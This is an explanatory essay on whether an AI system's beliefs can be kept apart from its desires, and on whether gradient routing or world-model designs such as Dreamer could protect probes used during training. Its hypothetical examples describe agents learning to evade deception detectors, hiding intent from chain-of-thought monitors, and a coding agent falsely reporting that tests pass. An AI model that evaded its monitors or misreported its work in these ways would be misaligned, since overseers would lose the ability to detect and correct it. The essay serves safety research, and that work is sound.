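# Separating beliefs from desires inside AI systems, and whether gradient routing can enforce the separation

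## What beliefs and desires are in a machine, and how training changes them

An AI system's beliefs are the internal states that represent how things are and that should change with evidence. Its desires are the internal states that rank outcomes or plans and so drive its choices. Philosophers developed this distinction to describe people, and AI researchers have borrowed it because training can alter both, often in a single step. Developers would like to correct a system's desires without distorting its beliefs. If they could, a tool that reads the system's beliefs might stay accurate through training, and developers could find and correct false beliefs.

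Nobody has settled whether beliefs and desires can be separated inside an AI system. *In highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that the human brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways, and that language models are very different in this respect. Gradient routing, a training method that lets chosen data change only chosen parts of a network, is one candidate for building this separation into a machine.

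### Belief and desire by the work they do

Action requires both a belief and a desire. A woman opens the cupboard because she wants tea and believes the tin is there. The belief alone wouldn't move her to act, and without it she would have no reason to open that door rather than another. If she finds the cupboard empty, she should give up the belief, but she can still want tea and usually will.

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in 1957, which Sobel and Copp (2001) quote in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but if the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list.

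Robert Stalnaker defined the two roles more exactly in 1984, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss his definitions in *AI Wellbeing*. An agent desires P if it tends to act in ways that would bring P about, supposing its beliefs were true. It believes P if it tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires, supposing P and its other beliefs were true. Each definition mentions the other state, so behaviour constrains only the combination of the two. A robot that turns left in a corridor may be seeking a charger it represents as on the left, or avoiding one it represents as on the right. Further observation rules out some combinations, but different guesses about the beliefs can often still fit the behaviour if the guesses about the desires change too, which is one reason to look inside the machine.

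Michael Smith tried to turn Anscombe's picture into a test of cause and effect. When a person has a perception with the content not-p, a belief that p tends to disappear, whereas a desire that p tends to last and to push her towards making p true. Sobel and Copp reply with cases that don't fit the test. Nicole admits that the existence of evil makes it look as though there is no God, but she still believes in God. Sue supports the 49ers only while they are winning, so her desire for them to win disappears when they fall behind. One could repair the test by requiring that the person accept the perception as evidence, but accepting something as evidence already involves believing something, so the test would presuppose the notion of belief it was supposed to explain.

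This hurts a philosophical definition more than it hurts an engineering one. An engineer can feed a network contrary evidence and record which internal states move, as long as she does not count every stubborn state as a desire. Hence the "ought" in the definition of belief above: Nicole's belief is still a belief. (Sobel and Copp think that definitions by norms run into the same circle, and as a point about analysis they may well be right.)

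Some theories distinguish beliefs from desires differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls the action-based view the most widely held, but it also describes the view that to desire something is to believe it is good. David Lewis argued that a version of this view leads to inconsistency within decision theory, because rational agents revise beliefs and desires by different rules; other philosophers have defended reformulated versions. Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with the representations that drive reward-based learning. On his account, a network that was trained on external rewards and is no longer learning would seem to have no desires, however persistently it pursued a target. The action-based view is more useful for predicting what a trained system will do.

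None of this requires a machine to have a mind. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) suggests "models" and "goals" as less loaded counterparts of belief and desire, and applies them even to a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Chalmers also separates currently active attitudes from stored ones. In a neural network, the active ones would be in the activations and the stored ones in the weights.

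### How a network learns

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The intermediate results, called activations, differ for every input. To train the network, developers choose a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working from the loss back towards the input, and the optimiser then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

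A network with two weights illustrates the whole process. Its input is 2, its first weight is 3 and its second weight is 0.5. The activation is 3 × 2 = 6, and the output is 0.5 × 6 = 3. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4. Working backwards, we can calculate the rate at which the loss changes with each quantity: −4 for the output, −4 × 6 = −24 for the second weight, −4 × 0.5 = −2 for the activation, and −2 × 2 = −4 for the first weight. Subtracting 0.01 times its rate from each weight raises the second weight to 0.74 and the first to 3.04. The output is now about 4.5 and the loss about 0.25.

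A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged but blocks the learning signal on its way back. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a value treated this way as "used but not differentiated through". With a stop-gradient on the middle activation, the output is still 3 and the second weight still moves to 0.74, but the first weight stays at 3 because no signal reaches it. A developer can therefore train the weights that use an activation without changing the weights that produced it.

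Language models go through this process at very large scale, with two main learning signals. One is next-token prediction, in which the model reads a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the model gets a correction at every position in the text.

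Reinforcement learning scores what the model does. The model writes a whole response, and a person, a program or another model gives the response a reward. Most current methods use a policy gradient, which has this shape:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, s is the prompt, a is the response, and π is the probability that the model gives that response. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely, and Ψ measures how good the response was. Suppose the model writes four answers to one prompt and they earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. If Ψ is each answer's reward minus the average reward of the other three, it is 2/3 for the good answers and −2/3 for the poor ones. The update then makes the good answers more likely and the poor ones less likely.

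Lambert uses a short piece of calculus to show why the reward can enter as a plain number. Training maximises the average reward, which is the sum over possible responses of each response's probability times its reward. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the average reward is therefore the average of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability. Computing this gradient does not require differentiating the reward, so no learning signal flows back through whatever produced the score.

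That gives only limited protection, because the log-probability of a response depends on all of the network's weights, including those that encode its beliefs, and a policy gradient can change any of them.

### Why both signals land on the same weights

In a standard language model, reinforcement learning adjusts the same network that next-token prediction trained, and that network has no part reserved for goals. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but the penalty compares output probabilities and doesn't distinguish changes in beliefs from changes in desires.

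What the two signals teach also overlaps. Human writing often describes people pursuing goals, so a network that predicts it well has to learn something about pursuing goals as well as about facts. Reinforcement learning often teaches skills. Lambert gives the example of Tülu 3, an openly documented language model whose last training stage used reinforcement learning to improve core skills such as mathematics.

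One finding might still suggest that a natural division exists. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, a term they use to include several preference-tuning methods. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the parameters unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They then repeated two of the training runs, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time. The resulting models matched those from the first runs in 94% and 90.5% of parameters, and did as well or better on the test tasks.

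But the changed parameters are scattered through nearly every layer and matrix at similar density, rather than forming a separate part of the network. The small normalisation layers are the main exception. Parameters also counted as "unchanged" if they differed by no more than 0.00001 at limited numerical precision, so very small changes do not show up. The experiments did not test what the changed parameters do. Several of the models had trained on mathematics, which could easily have changed their ability rather than anything like a desire.

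### Reading a network with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a network's activations. To build one for truth, she runs the network on statements that people have labelled true or false, records the activations at some layer, and fits a weighted sum of those activations that is high for true statements and low for false ones. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network. She then tests the probe on statements she didn't use to fit it.

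In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues probed a network they had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had received only sequences of moves, with no rules and no picture of the board, yet the probes could recover which squares held which discs. Such a result shows that the activations contain the information, but does not by itself show that the network uses it, because a probe may combine scattered pieces that the network never puts together.

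A probe can also detect the right content without detecting whether the system believes it or desires it. Chalmers notes that believing a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal. A probe that responds to the topic of war could fire in both cases. To count as a belief detector, it has to track what the system takes to be true, whether or not the system's goals favour it.

### Three kinds of separation

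Beliefs and desires can be separate in three ways. They are separate in representation if different activations carry them, in parameters if different weights produce them, and in updating if different signals change them. A system can have one kind of separation without the others.

Suppose a restaurant cook keeps a clipboard with two columns, one for what the storeroom holds and one for what to order. The columns are easy to tell apart, so the clipboard has separation in representation. The same cook fills in both, with the same habits of counting and rounding, so there is no separation in parameters. Now suppose the owner scolds the cook whenever a dish runs out. The cook may start ordering more, but he may also start recording less stock than there is, because a low count gets his orders approved. The owner meant to correct only the orders, but the scolding can also make the stock count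 inaccurate, so there is no separation in updating either.

Giving the count to a second employee separates the parameters. If the owner then scolds both employees for every shortage, the updates are still shared, and the second employee has the same reason to undercount as the cook had. The updates become separate when only checks against the shelves can correct the count, and complaints about the menu reach only the person who orders. A careful cook could in principle manage this alone, by learning about counting from the checks and about ordering from the complaints. In a network, this would take an update that moves shared weights only in directions that leave the beliefs unchanged, which looks harder to arrange than two sets of weights.

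Some software already has the clipboard's structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe simulated characters, built by Park and colleagues in 2023, that keep a running memory in plain English. Observations and goals are separate sentences in that memory, so a reader can tell them apart, but one language model interprets both and uses them to plan.

Distinguishing beliefs from desires helps developers diagnose failures. Suppose a coding agent reports that every test passes when some have failed. It may have misread the log, so that its internal states represent the tests as passing. Or those states may represent the failures correctly, and the agent reports success because such reports earned reward in training. A mistaken agent needs better evidence or training in reading logs, while one that misreports needs a change in what its choices favour. Penalising the false report does not distinguish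 between these causes, because the report is the same in both cases. If developers also penalise reports that contradict a probe of the agent's internal states, training can reduce the penalty in a network with shared weights by changing either the report or the state that the probe reads.

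## Whether training on a belief detector must ruin the detector

Penalising an agent for contradicting a probe is a form of interpretability-in-the-loop training, in which the output of a tool that reads a network's internal states feeds into the loss or the reward. The tool can be anything that turns activations into a number, such as a probe. Byrnes, replying to a reader, says it could also be a team of researchers who paused the model at every step, studied its activations for a week and rated them from 0 to 10 for scheming. Developers can look at the number without changing the network, but training on it does change the network, and many people in AI safety expect that change to make the number useless.

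### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If developers train a network to lower the output of a detector of unaligned thoughts, the training favours networks with fewer unaligned thoughts, but it also favours networks whose unaligned thoughts are harder to detect.

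Developers can't directly measure what they want to penalise. The penalty depends only on the detector's output, so a network that has stopped considering fraud gets the same penalty as one that considers fraud in a form the detector misses. With a simple detector, a small change to the weights may be enough to lower the penalty. For example, a probe that computes a weighted sum of activations will give a lower reading if training shifts the same information onto activations that the probe gives little weight.

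Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, stated the argument as a rule in 2025, which Byrnes quotes. If a model produces an output X by some method M, and developers can analyse M with a technique T, the rule is that they should train only on X. Mowshowitz calls training on T "The Most Forbidden Technique", because developers use T to find out whether a model is misbehaving, and training on it would take away that knowledge where they most need it. Passing the detector is some evidence about a model before such training, but afterwards it may only show that training has adapted the model to the detector.

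*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* restates the argument in terms of natural selection. Training removes the bad behaviours that interpretability tools catch, training for capability then produces new ones, and the next round removes those the tools catch. After many rounds, only the bad behaviours that escape every tool survive. The post suggests training on interpretability only once, with no capability training afterwards. Companies would also have to run their evaluations on the version from before that step and keep it as widely available as the new one. This would preserve a copy on which the tools still work, but it wouldn't make the single round safe, because one round can consist of thousands of small updates, each of which pushes the model towards whatever lowers the detector's output.

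The argument shows that training puts pressure on the detector, but not how quickly the detector fails. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* treats this as an empirical question, and compares probes with reward models, the networks that score responses in much of reinforcement learning. A common kind of reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of a language model's final activations, so it closely resembles a probe, and developers have trained on such scores without obvious harm to interpretability. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because a reward model is usually a separate network, and the model being trained can affect the activations behind the score only through the text it writes. Evidence from monitors that read a model's written reasoning is mixed. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that light optimisation against such a monitor improved behaviour,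 while heavy optimisation led the model to hide its intent.

### Why Byrnes makes an exception for brains

Byrnes thinks the argument is entirely right about straightforward training of language models. The one exception he allows is interpretability thorough enough to catch every problematic thought, which he calls a long shot. But he denies that the argument covers every learning system, and gives human compassion as a counterexample.

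People feel bad when they learn that a friend far away is suffering. They can't see or hear the friend, so the feeling must come from a belief. If such feelings are part of the brain's reward signal, as Byrnes holds, then the brain computes reward partly by reading its own world model. It does this throughout a lifetime of learning, yet most people can still tell when their friends are unhappy.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains why evolution might have built brains this way. A genome can specify a circuit that responds to the sight of a large spider, but it can't directly specify one that responds to the belief that a spider is behind the sofa. If the brain punished only the sight, a person would soon learn to avoid the punishment by shutting his eyes. Byrnes proposes that the reward is fed by a predictor that learns from occasions when the spider is in view. Thoughts about an unseen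 spider share many concepts with those occasions, so the predictor responds to them too, and real punishment follows. He suggests that a similar predictor responds to thoughts about other people.

This is a hypothesis about circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and people may reasonably doubt it. One of his readers can imagine such a system for spatial tasks, such as moving an object, but doubts that the brain has one for anything as complicated as caring about what others feel.

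According to Byrnes, the brain's separation of beliefs from desires protects the reading. Prediction errors update beliefs. *Valence & Beliefs*, part of his series on motivation, gives the example of a person who looks in his wallet and finds that it isn't full of cash, and whose world model is updated with that fact even though he wanted the opposite. Reward trains desires, which assign value to whatever thoughts the belief side supplies.

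"Valence" is Byrnes's word for this rating, and *Valence & Normativity* offers a simple model of it. A thought is made of many pieces, and its valence is roughly a weighted sum over them:

$$V = w_1 b_1 + w_2 b_2 + \dots + w_n b_n$$

Each b is how strongly a piece figures in the thought, and each w is how good or bad the brain has learned to consider that piece. The valence of imagining a teddy bear on your bed would combine your feelings about that bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things and things on your bed. Learning from reward changes the w's but not the b's.

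One objection is that people who hate traffic like the thought of avoiding it, although that thought also includes traffic. In a passage he rewrote in June 2026, Byrnes answers that someone who thinks about avoiding traffic is probably picturing clear roads. For other cases, such as pleasure at an enemy's defeat, he limits the claim by saying that the weighted sum describes the brain's learned guess at valence, which innate drives can override. He admits that he hasn't sorted out all the details. The argument about detectors doesn't depend on them, because it would work equally well with a complicated rating function. It requires only that reward can change the function and can't change the inputs through it.

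Byrnes writes that under that condition "the loop doesn't close." The detector reads beliefs, its output changes the reward, and the reward changes desires. No gradient runs from the reward back to the beliefs, so training creates no direct pressure to make the detector's reading less faithful.

Yudkowsky draws a similar distinction elsewhere in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. A wrong belief makes a system's predictions fail, so training can correct it, but a system with the wrong goals may do perfectly well on every case in training, so nothing corrects them. He concludes that capabilities will generalise further than alignment. The same asymmetry suggests why Byrnes's arrangement might be practical, because if prediction is enough to train beliefs, developers don't need to train them with reward as well. But prediction training would not by itself protect a detector in a network with shared weights.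 It favours having the right information somewhere in the network, and that information can be just as useful for prediction where the detector doesn't read it.

### One penalty, three kinds of update

In an invented example with one belief and one desire, a sales agent is deciding whether to make a misleading pitch. The evidence that the pitch would mislead the customer is x = 1. The agent's belief that it would mislead is b = u·x, where the belief weight u is 0.8, so b = 0.8. The agent makes the pitch with probability q = 0.5 + d·b, where the desire weight d is 0.25, so q = 0.7. Because d is positive, the agent finds the pitch more attractive the more it expects the pitch to mislead.

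A detector reads b. Whenever the agent makes the pitch, the developers charge it a penalty equal to the reading, so they are penalising the agent for misleading people knowingly. The expected penalty is

$$L = q\,b = (0.5 + d\,b)\,b = 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$$

Each update subtracts 0.1 times its gradient from each weight that is free to change.

Suppose the developers put this expected penalty in the loss and let the gradient pass through the detector. Raising b a little then raises the penalty in two ways. It raises the reading, which the agent incurs as a penalty with probability 0.7, so this path contributes 0.7 to the gradient. It also makes the pitch more likely, at a rate of 0.25, and each pitch carries a penalty of 0.8, so this path contributes 0.2. The total is 0.9, so u falls by 0.09 to 0.71. The agent now gives the same evidence less weight. Most of the fall comes from the path through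 the reading, which would push u down even if the agent's choices didn't depend on b.

Next, suppose the reading is used only as a reward and all the weights learn by policy gradient. The update treats the penalty as a fixed number, 0.8, so the contribution of 0.7 disappears. But u still affects how likely the agent is to make the pitch, and training lowers that likelihood by adjusting every weight that affects it. The remaining gradient is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and on average u falls by 0.02 to 0.78. The belief changes less, but still for a reason unrelated to evidence.

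Byrnes's arrangement corresponds to a policy gradient with a stop-gradient between the belief and the choice. Only d can change, so u stays at 0.80.

The desire weight d falls to 0.186 in every case. The chance of the pitch changes with d at a rate of b = 0.8, and each pitch carries a penalty of 0.8, so the gradient for d is 0.64 and d falls by 0.064. Protecting the belief therefore doesn't weaken the first correction to the desire.

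The differences grow if the developers repeat the update. After ten average updates, the results are as follows:

| Arrangement | Belief weight u | Desire weight d | Chance of misleading pitch | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Gradient passes through the detector | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Reward only, all weights learn | 0.81 | −0.34 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
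| Reward only, desire weight alone learns | 0.80 | −0.39 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Passing the gradient through the detector gives the lowest penalty, so a developer who looked only at the penalty would choose it. The resulting agent still makes the misleading pitch half the time. Its penalty is low mainly because the detector now reads 0.20 in a situation where it used to read 0.80.

When all the weights learn from reward, u ends up close to where it began, but that is partly luck. It falls to 0.75 over the first five updates and then climbs. By then d has become negative, so expecting to mislead makes the agent less likely to make the pitch, and training strengthens the belief because doing so makes the pitch rarer. A policy gradient moves a belief in whichever direction leads to better-rewarded choices, so the agent could just as easily come to see deception where there is none.

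The example is simplified in three ways. The 0.5 in the formula for q stands for all the agent's other reasons to make the pitch, and training never changes it. The agent also stores its belief in only one place, so when u falls, the information is lost. In a larger network, training could leave an accurate copy of the belief in activations that the detector doesn't read, which is the outcome Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz fear. Finally, the stop-gradient was easy to place because one weight is the belief and the other is the desire by definition.

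### How desires still get at beliefs

Byrnes claims only that reward doesn't change beliefs directly, and *Valence & Beliefs* describes several indirect routes. One is the choice of evidence. A person who would like to believe that socialists are violent can't simply decide to believe it, but he can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty and avoid thinking about what he is doing. His world model then learns from those stories in the ordinary way, and he ends up with a sincere belief. A stop-gradient wouldn't block this route, because the desire affects the belief by changing what he does and therefore what evidence he sees.

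Attention has a similar effect even when nobody goes looking for evidence. Someone who wants to open a coconut pictures it open while he thinks of methods, which is pleasant, so he keeps going. An engineer looking for flaws in her own design has to keep its failure in mind, which is unpleasant, so she tends to stop early. She may end up with detailed beliefs about how the design could work and few about how it could fail. A detector could read all these beliefs correctly and still give a misleading picture of the design.

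Byrnes also thinks the brain treats valence as a kind of sense data, which it predicts along with sights and sounds. A person's likes and dislikes therefore help define their concepts. People struggle to judge whether a dancer is talented if they dislike him, because "talented" is partly a label for things people feel good about. This also weakens the separation in representation, since a probe for the belief that the dancer is talented could partly measure whether the system likes him.

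He doubts that engineers could design these effects away without sacrificing too much. If an AI can use its full intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking and choose what to learn from, its desires will have some influence on its beliefs. If it can't, he finds it hard to believe that it will ever do innovative science at human level. This worries him less than it might, because he expects a sufficiently smart system to see the value of accurate beliefs and learn habits that compensate. People already do this when their mistakes would soon hurt them. For example, few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella. But an AI's mistaken beliefs about whether its developers would approve of a plan might not hurt it in the same way.

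Compassion, Byrnes's first example, has the same weakness. *Social drives 1* lists five ways sympathy can fail. The observer may not be thinking about the sufferer, may not feel that the sufferer is a person, may see them as an enemy or as unimportant, or may wrongly feel that they are doing well. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so people have a motive to bring about any of these states. The easiest method is to think about something else. This stops the bad feeling without helping the friend, much as a penalty stops when a detector no longer responds.

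Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking. He suggests that other drives hold their attention, including love, anxiety and the pleasure of imagining that others admire them for their compassion. If he is right, human sympathy depends on more than separate storage, and a machine built with the separation but without those other drives might learn to look away.

On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a note to his post admitting that his claim about gradients had been too simple. He imagines a probe for deception connected to the reward, and a belief side that already contains two deceptive plans, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. Prediction errors would neither create the undetected plan nor favour it. But if the system happens to try that plan and is rewarded, a kind of policy gradient will make the system more likely to use it again.

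Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the sales agent is honest 69% of the time, deceives detectably 30% of the time and deceives undetectably 1% of the time. An honest pitch earns 1 and a deceptive one earns 2, but the developers subtract 2 whenever the probe responds. Detectable deception then earns 0, and the average reward is 0.71. Undetectable deception earns 2, which is 1.29 above average, so each time it occurs, the update makes it more likely. The probe still works as it did before, but the developers have trained the agent towards plans that don't trigger it.

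Byrnes still considers this much less obviously doomed than the same training in a language model, because reward can't rearrange the belief side to create an undetectable plan. But he notes that a partial version of such a plan might earn some reward, and the system could then improve on it step by step. The protection also depends on what the belief side can already represent. A more capable system can generally think of more plans, so it seems more likely to think of one that the probe misses.

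### Whether the human detector is simply robust

One of Byrnes's readers proposes a simpler explanation for why compassion survives. The brain's detector for other people's feelings may be very robust because knowing what they feel is useful for many things besides sympathy. If so, separating beliefs from desires would matter less. Developers could keep a single network and try to set up training so that having easily monitored activations also helped the network do well. The reader notes that, as far as he knows, nobody has tried very hard to do this.

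Byrnes doesn't think the human detector is especially robust even with the separation, but he thinks it would be hopeless without it. He also says that the usefulness of knowing other people's feelings doesn't prevent the failure that worries Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz. A person will tend to keep an accurate model of those feelings if it is useful, but in that failure the accurate model survives too and has only become invisible to the detector.

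Byrnes's main example, which he admits may be controversial, is the social behaviour of many smart autistic adults. He thinks their innate reactions, such as arousal in response to eye contact, are so strong that they learn from early childhood to avoid triggering them, both by avoiding eye contact and by directing their attention in less conscious ways. An autistic person may then understand well that someone is angry without having the immediate reaction other people would. Some become better than average at predicting how others will behave. In Byrnes's terms, the belief is intact but its connection to desire is weak or absent.

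The second reply is more convincing because it doesn't depend on this account of autism. Someone who looks away from a beggar still believes the beggar is in need but avoids the feeling. The reply also limits what the human case can prove. Brains may show that a learning system can compute reward from its own beliefs for decades without destroying them, but they don't show that the reward will reliably respond when it should. A developer who wants to catch deception needs the beliefs to survive and the reward to respond reliably.

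Other readers suggest continuing to train on the detector but making it harder to evade. One would build a linear probe from a set of honest examples and a set of deceptive ones, and rebuild it throughout training, with the gradient also passing through the probe's construction. If training moved the representation of deception, the probe would move with it. The reader concedes that the probe would fail if the network came to encode the distinction nonlinearly, but doubts that training would favour such a complication. The proposal relies on this assumption about how networks learn, whereas Byrnes's arrangement removes the direct pressure to evade the detector.

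Another reader suggests storing what the system learns in words. An automated process improves a written prompt instead of the network's weights, and the developers then read the final prompt and decide whether to accept it. The model must understand the prompt to follow it, so the process favours clear instructions, and nobody penalises the prompt for its content while it is being improved. The reader expects such prompts to stay readable as long as they are in English, but is less sure that this holds for much more capable models.

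Byrnes writes that his own arrangement isn't a panacea and may not be viable at all, but that it deserves study because it isn't obviously doomed. In the discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, he has "strong concerns" that a version of the human drive for approval won't work in artificial general intelligence, though he has no airtight argument that it can't.

By the end of the exchange, the reader who had asked about robustness agreed that the main problem was how to isolate beliefs from desires in an AI system. Alex Cloud had suggested using gradient routing to do this, but cautioned that a language model may have no parameters responsible for desires and not beliefs.

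## Systems built with separate parts for beliefs and goals

Cloud's caution concerns networks in which training has already mixed beliefs with desires. Engineers could avoid the mixing by building one part that predicts the world and another that chooses what to do, and by deciding in advance which training signals reach each part. Several groups have built or proposed such systems, though many of them wanted faster learning or more sensible behaviour, not to protect a probe.

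### Goals defined on a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, wanted to stop agents from deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau had argued that an agent that maximises an observed reward would use a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace its own observations, to show itself the highest reward all the time. Hibbard points out that people often care about things they can't observe. He can't see or hear his dogs, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. A false picture of happy dogs wouldn't give him what he wants, so he has a reason to avoid one.

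His agent therefore learns a model of its environment first, and then computes utility from that model:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q), \qquad u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q^*)\, u_{q^*}(h, z)$$

Here h is the agent's history of actions and observations, q is a candidate model, and ρ(q) is the model's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. The model's hidden states, z, represent the parts of the world that the agent can't see. The first formula picks the most probable model given the history. The second averages the utility of the possible hidden states, weighted by their probability under the model. Utility doesn't appear in the first formula, so for a given history, what the agent wants doesn't affect which model it adopts.

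One of Hibbard's examples has three on-off variables that follow a rule, except that one of them departs from it 1% of the time. The agent observes two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite both readings. Once it has learned the rule, it can predict that overwriting the readings would stop it from noticing the departures. Its guesses would get worse and its utility would fall, so it doesn't overwrite them.

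Hibbard gives two such examples but no general proof. The first also depends on the 1%, because in a fully predictable environment, an agent that had already learned the rule would have no further reason to look.

A bigger difficulty is that the programmer has to write the goal before the model exists. If the goal is for John Smith to be healthy, the agent must find parts of its learned model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. Hibbard assumes that an algorithm can do this matching, and accepts that the agent may fail if nothing in the model fits. In a neural network, the algorithm would have to be something like a probe, which could pick out the wrong internal state.

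The match can also change as the model keeps learning. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a utility function of this kind must depend on the agent's entire history, because the model does. If the agent discovers that John Smith has been ill for a year, it has to lower the high utility it had already assigned to that year. A corrected belief should change the agent's evaluation in this way without changing its goal.

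### Dreamer keeps reward maximisation out of the world model

Hibbard left open how to train such a system at scale. The Dreamer agents, a series of reinforcement learning systems for games and robotics, show one way. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes the second version, which repeats a cycle of playing and learning. The agent plays a game and stores the images, actions and rewards. From these records, a world model with 20 million parameters learns to encode each image as a compact state, predict the next state from the current state and an action, and predict the reward.

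The world model then stays fixed while two much smaller networks, an actor and a critic with a million parameters each, learn from imagined play. Starting from a state in the records, the actor picks an action and the world model predicts what happens, and they repeat this for 15 steps. The critic learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each imagined state, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to more reward. The improved actor then plays the real game and adds to the records.

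The world model is fixed at this stage, so training the actor and critic doesn't change its representations. This is close to the arrangement Byrnes wants. On Atari games, the actor learns by policy gradient. For tasks such as making a simulated robot walk, the gradient passes back through the frozen world model to measure how a different movement would have changed the outcome, but it still updates only the actor. The original Dreamer, in *Dream to Control* (2019), also trained its actor this way.

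Reward does reach the world model by another route, because the model learns to predict it. Hafner and colleagues tested the effect of this route by blocking the gradient from predicting reward before it reached the model's states. Scores rose on 15 Atari games, fell on 22 and stayed within 5% on 18. When they instead blocked the gradient from predicting images, scores fell on 51 of the 55 games. The agent could evidently learn nearly everything it needed about these games from their images. The experiment measured game scores, not the accuracy of beliefs, but it suggests that keeping reward out of the world model does little harm to performance.

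Video Pinball shows a possible drawback of separating beliefs from goals. Dreamer 2 did badly at the game, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that this is because the ball occupies a single pixel. Leaving out the ball barely increases the error of a model that learns by reconstructing images, although the ball matters more to the player than anything else on the screen. Training a model to predict its data gives more weight to details that take up more of the data, but a goal may depend on a detail that takes up very little.

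Later versions keep the same general division. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) tested the third version, Dreamer 3, on more than 150 tasks. Dreamer 3 also trains its critic on replayed experience. Those states come straight from the world model's encoder, so a developer copying the design to protect beliefs would need to block the critic's gradient there. The division is also convenient for research. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) changes how the world model learns its representations but keeps Dreamer 3's actor and critic training, so any improvement must come from the world model.

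Dreamer 4 is more relevant to language models because its world model is also a transformer. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes its three training phases. The world model first learns to predict Minecraft video. The developers then add "agent tokens", which carry the current task, and train the system to predict the recorded players' actions and rewards. Finally, reinforcement learning on play simulated by the world model updates only the small networks that choose actions and estimate value, while the transformer stays frozen.

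The agent tokens, which carry information about the task, can read everything else in the transformer, but nothing else can read them. Suppose most of the recorded players who were looking for diamonds found some. If the world model had access to the task, it might learn to predict diamonds whenever the task was to find them, whatever the player did. This wishful thinking would come from ordinary prediction training, without any reward. Hafner and colleagues call the one-way rule crucial because it means that only actions, and not the task, can directly influence the model's predictions.

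The separation is incomplete, though. In the second phase, the losses for predicting actions and rewards also train the transformer, which is still learning to predict video. It is frozen only in the last phase, reinforcement learning. Hafner and colleagues report that training the whole transformer in that phase would bring small additional benefits but require more compute.

Dreamer 4 also prevents the actor from influencing which data the world model learns from, which a stop-gradient can't do. In earlier Dreamers, the world model learned from the results of the actor's own actions. Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, entirely from a fixed set of recordings. But the recordings may not cover the situations a new policy would lead to, and an actor trained on imagined play can learn to exploit the world model's errors about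 them.

### When the goal decides what the model contains

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, also plans with a learned model, but that model learns to predict rewards, the value of positions and the moves its search is likely to choose, rather than to reconstruct images. As Hafner and colleagues point out, all its training information is therefore specific to the task. This works very well for board games and Atari. But if a MuZero agent earned reward only for leaving a maze, nothing in its training would make the model record the colour of the walls unless the colour helped it find the exit. If the developers later wanted the agent to find the red wall, they couldn't simply give it a new goal, because it might lack the beliefs about colour that the goal requires.

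MuZero's training still asks for accurate predictions of reward. A more direct way to connect the two parts is to train the model to increase return, meaning the total reward that the agent earns. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in *Mismatched No More* (2022). They were responding to a real problem, which is that a model can be accurate on average and still lead to poor choices, because the agent seeks out the few places where the model is wrong. Their method trains the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected return. For a single decision, such a bound looks like this:

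$$\log \mathbb{E}_p[R] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log R + \log \frac{p}{q}\right]$$

R is the return, p is the true probability of each outcome, and q is the probability the model assigns to it. Training increases the right-hand side. The first term favours a model that predicts outcomes with high returns, and the second penalises the model when q differs from p.

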